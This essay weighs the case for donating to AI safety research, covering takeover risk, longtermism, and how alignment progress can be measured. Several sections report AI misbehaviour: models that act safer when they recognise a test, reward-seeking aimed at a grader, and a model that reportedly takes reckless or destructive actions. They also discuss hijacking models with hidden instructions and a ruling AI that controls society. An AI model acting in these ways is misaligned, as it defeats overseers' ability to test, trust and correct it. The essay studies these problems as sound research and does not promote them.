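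But Thorstad could fairly reply that this depends on the choice of scale. Claude's 16-point gain in little more than a year is a steady climb on Epoch's index but a ninefold increase in METR's horizon. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as an exponential function of Epoch's index, so on their scale the same gain is almost nine millionfold, though nobody would conclude that Claude became nine million times more intelligent. Their test for a self-sustaining acceleration gives the same result on all these scales, so it is a better guide than the shape of any one curve.

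### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods are improving quickly but expect their effects to arrive slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools. It rejects the idea that AI is a separate species that might become superintelligent.

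Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and adopting those products. Narayanan gives the example of programming. Large language models are the invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Early in adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Much later, people may change how they live and work to take advantage of software made for each person. A breakthrough in the first stage doesn't remove the delays in the others. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly.

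Data from companies fit this picture so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. The survey is weaker evidence about the future, because the models available for much of the past three years were far less capable than today's, and executives may be poor forecasters.

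Narayanan has since clarified when his argument applies. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a discontinuity. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and that the jobs of the future would be radically different.

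Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, instead of plans to control a superintelligence. A hospital with offline backups, for instance, can recover from a cyberattack whether a criminal or an AI system launched it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, summarises their warning that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. She objects that gradual effects do not make a technology normal. Effects that start gradually could still become far larger than those of electricity.

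Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt some routes to catastrophe. AI cannot misuse control of an army or a power grid until somebody gives it that control or it breaks in. But criminals don't wait for regulators or for large firms to reorganise, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Resilience helps against both kinds of attack, so a donor who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has reason to move money from research on controlling superintelligence to cyber defence and biosecurity, but not necessarily to give less overall.

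### Catastrophe without an explosion

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AI self-improvement is substantially less likely than people assume. He also notes that catastrophe doesn't require it, because people could build dangerous superintelligent AI without help from AI. Carlsmith's six premises, for example, do not include an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad welcomes arguments of this kind but thinks they face further problems. Slower progress gives people more time to react and rival AI systems more time to compete for power. Less capable systems may be able to hack banks or misfire weapons, but Thorstad points out that causing a financial disaster is very different from destroying humanity. A distant danger would also strengthen the case for waiting, since a later generation that is richer and better informed could do the work instead.

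Thorstad's case for waiting is weakest on the speed of AI progress. The blogger Noah Smith argues in the Noahpinion article that even steady progress at the current rate would make AI superhuman in most areas within a fairly small number of years. That would leave people little time to react, even without an intelligence explosion. But Smith doesn't show that superhuman systems would have the motive or the means to disempower everyone, so he leaves Thorstad's point about the size of the catastrophe unanswered.

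Progress could also be very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in tasks that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, than in AI abilities generally. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, similarly doubts that automating AI research would soon produce general superintelligence, because AI would still need slow practice on real-world problems. Uneven progress would make a sudden takeover of everything less likely, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, since a program can quickly check whether an attack has worked.

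On Smith's view, safety spending does the least good in the most frightening scenario, an intelligence explosion. Smith argues that if AI can start one at some level of capability, halving the speed of progress might only delay it from 2032 to 2037, and alignment research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

If a donor gives an explosion a 10 per cent chance, thinks it would have a 30 per cent chance of causing extinction, and puts the risk without an explosion at 0.2 per cent, the total risk is about 3.2 per cent. If the field spends $1.8 billion a year and Jones's η is 0.01, an extra $1 million saves about 1,400 lives. If the donor instead gave an explosion a 1 per cent chance, the total risk would be 0.5 per cent and the extra $1 million would save about 220 lives, slightly more than the 200 that the health charity saves.

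However, if Smith is right that alignment research couldn't keep up with an explosion, the extra money reduces only the risk from gradual progress. It saves fewer than 90 lives, even if the donor is convinced an explosion is likely. For the field to beat the health charity in that case, the risk from gradual progress alone would have to be at least 0.45 per cent.

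## How much the long-run future should count

The 0.45 per cent threshold is based only on the 8 billion people alive today. A donor who also counts everyone who might live later can use a far lower threshold, because extinction would prevent those lives too.

### Why a tiny reduction in risk can seem worth so much

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live around the stars in our supercluster of galaxies, which number about 10 trillion. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny share of the possible lives, while extinction would lose them all. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction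 by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. They compare spending on AI safety with spending on anti-malarial nets. They put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent or more, and think that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would remove at least a hundredth of that risk. The money would therefore have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

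Their most cautious estimate is 100 trillion future lives, assuming that people stay on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives per century. On that estimate, spending $1 million on AI safety saves a million lives in expectation, compared with 250 if the money buys bed nets, which they estimate cost $4,000 per life saved. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, which makes the advantage of AI safety 10 billion times larger.

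The main estimate is so large because an average over possible futures depends mostly on the one with the most people. A 0.01 per cent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to the expected number of future people, while a 50 per cent chance that nobody lives after us only halves that number.

The estimate of what $1 billion achieves is much less secure. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard evidence for it, and they made it when Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year on AI. Open Philanthropy now expects to commit more than thirty times as much. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and they are unsure whether the argument would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on such work. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) likewise describes the standard case for longtermism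 as one about the present marginal value of reducing a few risks. But even on the cautious estimate of the future, the next dollar could achieve a thousand times less than Greaves and MacAskill assumed and still do more good than a dollar spent on bed nets, so evidence of waste will hardly affect their conclusion if they are right about the size of the future.

### What the future is worth if the danger never ends

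Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts for the sake of argument that we should maximise expected value and that creating happy people is good. He uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that the future may still be worth much less than longtermists think. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

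v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If existential risk stays at 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries in expectation, compared with 999 if the risk stays at 0.1 per cent.

Suppose a grant cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth this century plus everything after it, which comes to v/r. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which does not depend on the size of the risk. Halving a risk of 20 per cent raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 4.5, and halving a risk of 2 per cent raises it from 49 to 49.5. Removing all of this century's risk adds only one century, however large the risk was. A higher risk leaves more for the grant to remove, but if the risk stays high in later centuries, the future that the grant protects is likely to be shorter.

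A donor who can cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points does even less good in a dangerous world. Cutting it by one point is worth half a century if the risk is 2 per cent, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20 per cent.

Thorstad also tries assumptions that are more favourable to longtermists. With a 20 per cent risk per century, cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is worth 0.1 centuries in the basic model. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, the cut is worth 0.5 centuries. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If value does not grow but the grant also cuts the risk by 10 per cent in every future century, the combined cuts are worth 0.56 centuries.

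The value of one century is still large. If a century contains 10 billion lives, a tenth of that value is a billion lives. Thorstad grants that his argument does little against safety work that is cheap enough to be justified by its benefits to people alive now. He disputes the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than fighting poverty or disease.

### The time of perils

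Longtermists can restore the astronomical value of reducing existential risk by assuming that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a time of perils. Thorstad assumes a risk of 20 per cent a century until the danger passes, and calculates how many centuries a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
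|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The danger has to end quickly because humanity is unlikely to survive a long period of it. With a 20 per cent risk in each century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two centuries, but only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving 20. The risk after that also has to be tiny, or the safe period will not last long.

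Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall far and fast. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how wisdom would reduce the risk that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they will gain less from extra consumption and spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this the best of the arguments, but it assumes that consumption causes the risk, whereas most of the feared dangers come from new technology. Space settlement would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the existential risk this century at one in 10,000 from all natural causes and one in six overall. A small settlement on Mars would offer little protection against a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

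AI itself might end the time of perils. Bostrom has suggested that it could give a single entity control of civilisation and the ability to manage every other existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such control might last, because a ruling AI could watch the whole of society, copy itself and never grow old. If its goals were good, it could stop people from making pandemics or building a dangerous rival. The transition to superintelligence might also be a danger that humanity faces only once.

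Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but leaves it for later. It fits the beliefs of people who fear superintelligence better than the appeals to wisdom or space do, because these people already expect AI powerful enough to control the world. But preventing every catastrophe for thousands of centuries is harder than surviving the arrival of AI. If the ruling AI failed to prevent one every hundred centuries on average, the later risk would be 1 per cent per century, and the 10 per cent cut would be worth at most about two centuries. Permanent control could also make the future terrible, and Greaves and MacAskill warn that a dictator could use AI to make his ideology last indefinitely. Readers who accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology have no reason to expect AI to end the danger.

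Even a small chance of a time of perils can greatly change an expected-value calculation. Suppose a donor gives a 1 per cent chance to the bottom-left entry in the table and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 per cent. The 10 per cent cut is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as for someone who rules out the time of perils. Thorstad's objections can show that the scenario is unlikely, but they don't justify near-certainty that it is false.

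### Mistakes in counting future lives

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, if 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. Thorstad replies that this calculation treats the risk over ten million centuries as if we could change it now. The risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long. People alive today can affect this century's risk but can do very little about the risk in most later centuries.

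Many estimates also ignore other ways humanity could die out. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion effort to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20 per cent a century and assumes that the money reduces biological risk only in this century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best health charities.

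This correction matters less for AI if AI accounts for much of the total risk. In Thorstad's model, cutting one danger by 1 per cent is worth 1 per cent of a century multiplied by that danger's share of the total risk. The biological risk in the example is less than a thousandth of the total. If AI made up half of the total, a 1 per cent cut in AI risk would be worth 0.5 per cent of a century, or 50 million lives.

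Finally, Thorstad objects that longtermists count how many people a planet could support instead of how many will live there. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, even without a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate is more than 3,000 times larger.

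Nobody can forecast birth rates for thousands of years, and groups that have many children could come to make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. He is more willing to make an exception for conscious digital minds, which somebody could program to multiply. If such minds are possible, they probably account for most of the value that longtermists see in the future.

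But digital minds also complicate the argument for preventing an AI takeover. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI that took over might settle the stars itself and create huge numbers of conscious workers. The loss would then depend on how well those workers lived, and could be much smaller or larger than the loss of future human lives alone.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a sure benefit for an extremely small chance of an enormous one.

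Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but if you take it, the thousand will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. They consider fanaticism, which favors such gambles, one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

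One reply is that avoiding fanaticism also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine trading a sure benefit for a slightly less likely but much larger one, then repeating the trade many times. Each trade looks sensible, but the last gamble has almost no chance of paying off. Anyone who rejects that gamble must at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of a larger prize, however much larger the prize is.

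Greaves and MacAskill also reply that spending on AI safety doesn't involve such tiny probabilities. They think $1 billion would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to reduce a risk of about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. A $10,000 donation would have only a one in ten billion chance, but if 100,000 donors all decided not to give for that reason, the $1 billion would never be spent. The same reasoning would persuade most people not to vote.

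This is a good defence of small donations, but a donor can still object to relying on a small chance that the future is enormous. Greaves and MacAskill's middle estimate, a quintillion future lives, could come entirely from a one in a billion chance that humanity fills the solar system. They answer that their conclusion about AI needs only the cautious estimate, which involves no space settlement. But that estimate assumes that humanity survives for 10,000 centuries. Thorstad calculates that a constant risk of 20 per cent a century would reduce its 100 trillion lives to 40 billion. Their argument therefore needs a reasonable chance that the danger will pass. A 1 per cent chance of that is far higher than the chance that the mugger is telling the truth, but a one in a billion chance is much closer to it.

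### Moral objections

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, warns that people who believe trillions of lives are at stake could excuse atrocities or neglect of the world's poor as minor by comparison. Greaves and MacAskill reply that moral limits on serious harm can be absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always a harmless way to achieve about as much. For example, they say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

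That reply protects people who accept such limits, but not a strict utilitarian whose harmless option is slightly worse. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability outweighs any massacre. Greaves and MacAskill argue that personal freedoms matter less as the stakes rise, as in wartime, so they need to explain why the rules against killing and torture don't weaken too. Torres's warning is a strong reason to put firm limits on what anyone may do for the future, but a weaker objection to paying researchers to test AI models, which breaks no such limit.

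Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, objects that longtermists don't examine the economic and political institutions that cause suffering now. A longtermist could answer that reforming those institutions may also be the best way to protect future people, since companies competing for profit are building the dangerous AI. If Crary is right about the causes, donors should give more to political reform and less to technical research, but it would not follow that future people matter less.

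The blog post *against longtermism* (2020) criticizes an earlier draft by Greaves and MacAskill for telling people to ignore what their actions do over the next 100 to 1,000 years. In the 2021 version, they compare only options that do no net harm in the near future. That deals with active harm, but a donor who follows them would still let people die of malaria when the money could have saved them.

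Other critics think people in the far future should count for less. With a discount of even 1 per cent a year, an endless future would be worth only about as much as a century at today's value, which defeats the astronomical argument. Greaves and MacAskill say nearly all moral philosophers reject discounting people's welfare merely because it comes later. In one survey, 38 per cent of economists agreed. The discount also has the ugly consequence of making one life today worth about 150 lives 500 years from now.

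A more appealing objection is that nobody is wronged if happy people never come to exist, so extinction would be terrible for those who die but no loss to anyone else. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a large population could exist whether or not AI takes over, so preventing a takeover would improve those lives instead of adding new ones. This reply works only if the AI keeps people alive or creates minds that can suffer, and not if it simply kills everyone.

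### What remains without longtermism

Rejecting longtermism changes how much money the field could usefully spend. The table below extends the $4 billion threshold, which is based on Jones's low values, to donors who also count future people. In the table, creating a life has the same value as saving one.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Yearly spending at which the next dollar does equal good |
|---|---|---|
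| Only people alive now | 8 billion | $4 billion |
| Also 30 billion people still to be born | 38 billion | $19 billion |
| 10 billion lives a century, with a constant 20% total risk | 50 billion | $25 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate | 100 trillion | $50 trillion |

The last figure is more than a third of world output. It shouldn't be taken literally, because η would surely fall long before spending reached that level, but it does mean that someone who accepts the cautious estimate will hardly ever think the field has too much money.

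The field's $1.8 billion a year is below all four thresholds, so on these values a donor can prefer it to the health charity today without being a longtermist. If η is ten times smaller, the thresholds fall to $400 million, $1.9 billion, $2.5 billion and $5 trillion. The field would then be overfunded for donors who count only the living, close to the limit for those who expect a shrinking population, and still far too small for Greaves and MacAskill.

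Rejecting longtermism also makes delaying advanced AI harder to justify. Bostrom noted that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the chance that those people die of old age before new technology can save them. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of those alive. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, which is an extreme assumption, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. For a longtermist who expects humanity to last a million years, a reduction of about one in a million would be enough.

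Eight billion living people are at stake, whether or not future people count. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that extinction would shorten the lives of people then alive by an average of 40 years, and he put this loss in the same range as the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease. So a critic who refutes longtermism still has to show that the risk is small or that safety spending does little to reduce it.

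## How progress on alignment could be measured

Nobody can observe how much safety spending reduces the risk of catastrophe. To judge whether another dollar is worth spending, we need to know how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe, but we have only one history, in which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Even if we could rerun history, telling a 1 per cent risk from a 0.9 per cent risk with the confidence that medical trials usually require would take about 150,000 histories in which donors spent the money and another 150,000 in which they didn't.

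Defenders of the field can't show that Jones's η is as high as 0.01, and critics can't show that it is as low as 0.001, so both have to argue from things that people can count.

### From money to a lower risk

A grant can pay researchers to write papers on methods that raise models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If models with better scores also behave better in realistic tests, and then in real use, the grant makes a catastrophe less likely. Funders can easily count the early results, such as papers, but those counts stay the same even if a later step fails.

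When salaries rise, the number of researchers grows more slowly than funding, and some of the researchers funded would have done the same work for a company anyway. The number of papers can also rise because researchers relabel their existing work as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that people tend to count anything from a safety team as safety research, and that applicants to a grantmaker that funds safety have a reason to describe ordinary capability work as safety.

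A good paper may never change a model that anyone uses. Some research also has no benchmark score to improve, so a funder who went by scores alone would not fund it. Ren and colleagues, for example, had to leave out interpretability research because it had no well-established benchmarks.

An AI system's good behaviour in use is weak evidence about whether it would cause a catastrophe, because it can behave well in a billion conversations without ever having had a realistic chance to seize power.

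### The Safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, so the criticism came from inside the field. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best separates the models. That sum captured 71 per cent of the variation, so they treated it as a measure of each model's general capability.

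Next, Ren and colleagues checked whether the more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 per cent means that a safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as general capability does, zero means no relationship, and −100 per cent means the reverse order. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent, and they called anything below 40 per cent low. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

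| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31% |
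| Avoiding unethical behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked general capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

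Suppose the average safety score rises from 60 to 75 between two generations of models. If the increase in capability between them would normally raise the score to 73, safety work accounts for only about two of the 15 points. The other 13 may be real improvements, since people benefit when models repeat fewer misconceptions. But companies were going to make their models more capable anyway, so a donor would gain little by funding those improvements.

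The benchmarks at the bottom of the table are harder to use for safetywashing, because more capable models did worse on them. They cover some of the dangers that researchers in the field worry about most. But a model can do well on the weapons benchmark because it knows no biology, so a good score there doesn't show that anyone made a capable model safe.

Sometimes a better formula can separate the property being measured from general accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, for which lower is better. This score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, while a less well calibrated model that is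 right 95 per cent of the time and always gives 85 per cent confidence scores about 0.06. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure that kept only the calibration part.

A correlation across models doesn't show its cause. The companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety work, which would explain some of the correlation. Ren and colleagues also go further than their evidence when they call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research. They show that verbal arguments are bad at predicting which benchmarks track capability, but they don't test whether the theorists identified the right dangers, and they grant that speculation can help find ways AI might fail.

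### What audits have found since

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often disagreed about which models were safer. For refusing harmful requests and for avoiding bias, the correlations were often close to zero or negative. Rankings on some kinds of safety benchmark, including ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with general capability than with one another.

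One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, is which of Maria and John is strong, given only that both often go to the gym. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

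Safety is several different things, so benchmarks can disagree even if they are well made. Models that refuse more harmful requests, for instance, also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A funder therefore can't assume that a higher score on one benchmark means a model is safer overall.

Some scoring rules reward models that have no safety skill. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 models tested, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Another, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries but makes no progress gets the same score as one that refuses.

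Wang and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. Across seven models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64 with correctly recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge, which suggested a strong trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation disappeared (+0.02).

Safety benchmarks also test for the wrong things if the concern is extinction. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only well-understood risks. Two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A benchmark without that distinction may count an insult and a recipe for a pathogen as equal failures.

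Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying how often a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95 per cent of hateful requests and 85 per cent of sexual ones, but sexual requests are so much more common that the model would comply with them about 130 times as often. This result follows from their formula, though two others they print do not. The method suits harms that happen every day, but it can't be applied to an AI takeover, because nobody knows how often a system in use will have an opportunity to attempt one.

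### Tests that models recognise

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, and the test then no longer measures what it is meant to. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, including two researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from a test. If we pick one test record and one real record at random, Claude Opus 4.6 rates the test record as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. The weakest models do so 76 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest was the best at this.

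Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show how well models can recognise a test when prompted, not how often they do so unprompted. Other evidence they cite suggests that models do recognise tests unprompted. Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In other experiments, researchers changed the internal signals linked to this awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed too.

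A model's ability to recognise tests can make a useless fix look good. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 12.5 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, researchers will see misbehaviour in 10 per cent of them. If further training teaches it to recognise 80 per cent, they will see misbehaviour in 2.5 per cent, although the model is as dangerous in real use as before.

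A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Developers therefore can't correct for this bias by subtracting a fixed amount from their results.

A model's good behaviour can mislead even if the model doesn't know it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that a model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that aims to do what its developers intended will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by training a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the model's behaviour follows the new belief, it was probably seeking approval. This test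 is more informative than another benchmark score because the two kinds of model should behave differently in it.

### Companies that grade their own models

Much of the public evidence about the newest models comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside them. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model improves on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, and that it flatters users much less and invents fewer facts. It also reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Recognising a test doesn't give a model more factual knowledge, so the drop in invented facts is probably largely real. Better behaviour on tests of misconduct is harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

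Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 concludes that the model is more aligned than other developers' models. Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the tests, runs them and sells the model. If it also uses its own models as graders, they may share the new model's blind spots. But the card reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that Anthropic's analysis of its internal workings indicates that it knows these actions are wrong. Publishing such unflattering results is evidence of candour, but it doesn't show that the measurements are accurate.

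Testing by outsiders can remove the conflict of interest. The Mythos 5 card also gives a result from a benchmark by the company Gray Swan, which tests whether instructions hidden in a text can hijack a model. Mythos 5 did better on it than any earlier model. An outside test doesn't solve the other problems, since a model may recognise Gray Swan's tests as easily as Anthropic's.

Another weakness of scorecards that combine many results into one grade is that the grade depends on how the results are weighted. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm and last at recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge, so whoever chooses the weights can put it near the top or the bottom. Scorecards that grade companies' published policies measure what the companies have promised, and a company can improve its grade by writing a better document.

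### What defenders can measure

Defenders of the field answer that researchers can measure specific failures before and after a fix. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. The researchers who moved the coin in a video game could likewise check that their agent went for the coin after a fix. Funders can pay for results like these and verify them.

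Comparing Opus 4.8 with its predecessors gives weaker evidence than the coin experiment, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways, including capability. The cleaner method is to apply the fix to only one of two copies of the same model. Ren and colleagues accept that this works, but warn that researchers often abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

Researchers can measure something closer to the actual harm when the danger is people misusing AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring what a person can do with an AI model's help. Suppose 100 volunteers try a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, and five of the 50 without AI succeed, compared with 15 of the 50 with AI. If new safeguards reduce the 15 to six, they have removed nine-tenths of the model's help. A rise in general capability alone can't produce that result, since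 a more capable model would normally help more.

Defenders can also point out that other sciences fund work before anyone can observe a payoff. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages. This is a fair reply to critics who would fund only what can be measured, but it doesn't establish how much to spend, and it would equally justify research into present harms. The payoff from prime numbers also became visible eventually, whereas if humanity survives advanced AI, people will still disagree about whether alignment research was the reason.

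Safety engineers set targets for the probability of dangerous failures in industrial systems, and they can check those targets before a disaster happens by estimating how often each part fails. Yu and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt these methods. The methods should work well for accidents and ordinary misuse. They will work less well for scheming, because an AI, unlike a pump, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

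### What a convincing measurement would look like

A funder that wanted to measure the return on its money would, before spending it, name a failure that could plausibly lead to catastrophe, such as agents breaking into systems they have no permission to use. That would stop anyone from later picking whichever score happened to rise. Researchers would apply the new method to one of two copies of a model, check that both copies were still equally capable, and test them on tasks that neither the developers nor the model had seen. They would report how often the model could tell that it was being tested, and compare the results with records of real use. People with no stake in the outcome would grade the tests.

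The funder would also need to know what would have happened without its money. If 40 proposals looked equally good and it could afford 20, it could choose by lottery and compare, three years later, how many methods from the funded and unfunded groups had reached deployed models. The cost would have to include all 20 grants, including those that failed.

Suppose the 20 grants cost $20 million and produce one method that cuts break-ins by three-quarters, two years before companies would have found it themselves. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, spread evenly over 20 years. If break-ins caused all of that risk, the grants would save 6 million lives in expectation, compared with 4,000 if the money went to the health charity. The grants would do more good than the charity as long as break-ins caused more than 1/1,500 of the risk.

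That calculation assumes that the improvement carries over in full to systems capable of causing extinction. If only a hundredth of it does, break-ins would have to account for about a fifteenth of the risk. Experiments on today's models can't establish how much of the improvement carries over or what share of the risk comes from break-ins, so even a donor with excellent data would have to estimate both.

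## What spending on alignment research has produced

No funder has run such an experiment, so the next best approach is to review the main research programmes and ask what each found, whether anyone uses the results, and whether companies would have produced them without donors' money.

### Learning from human feedback

Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback more than any other alignment method. People repeatedly pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is trained to get high scores from the second. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for. Companies now train nearly all commercial chatbots with this method or a similar one.

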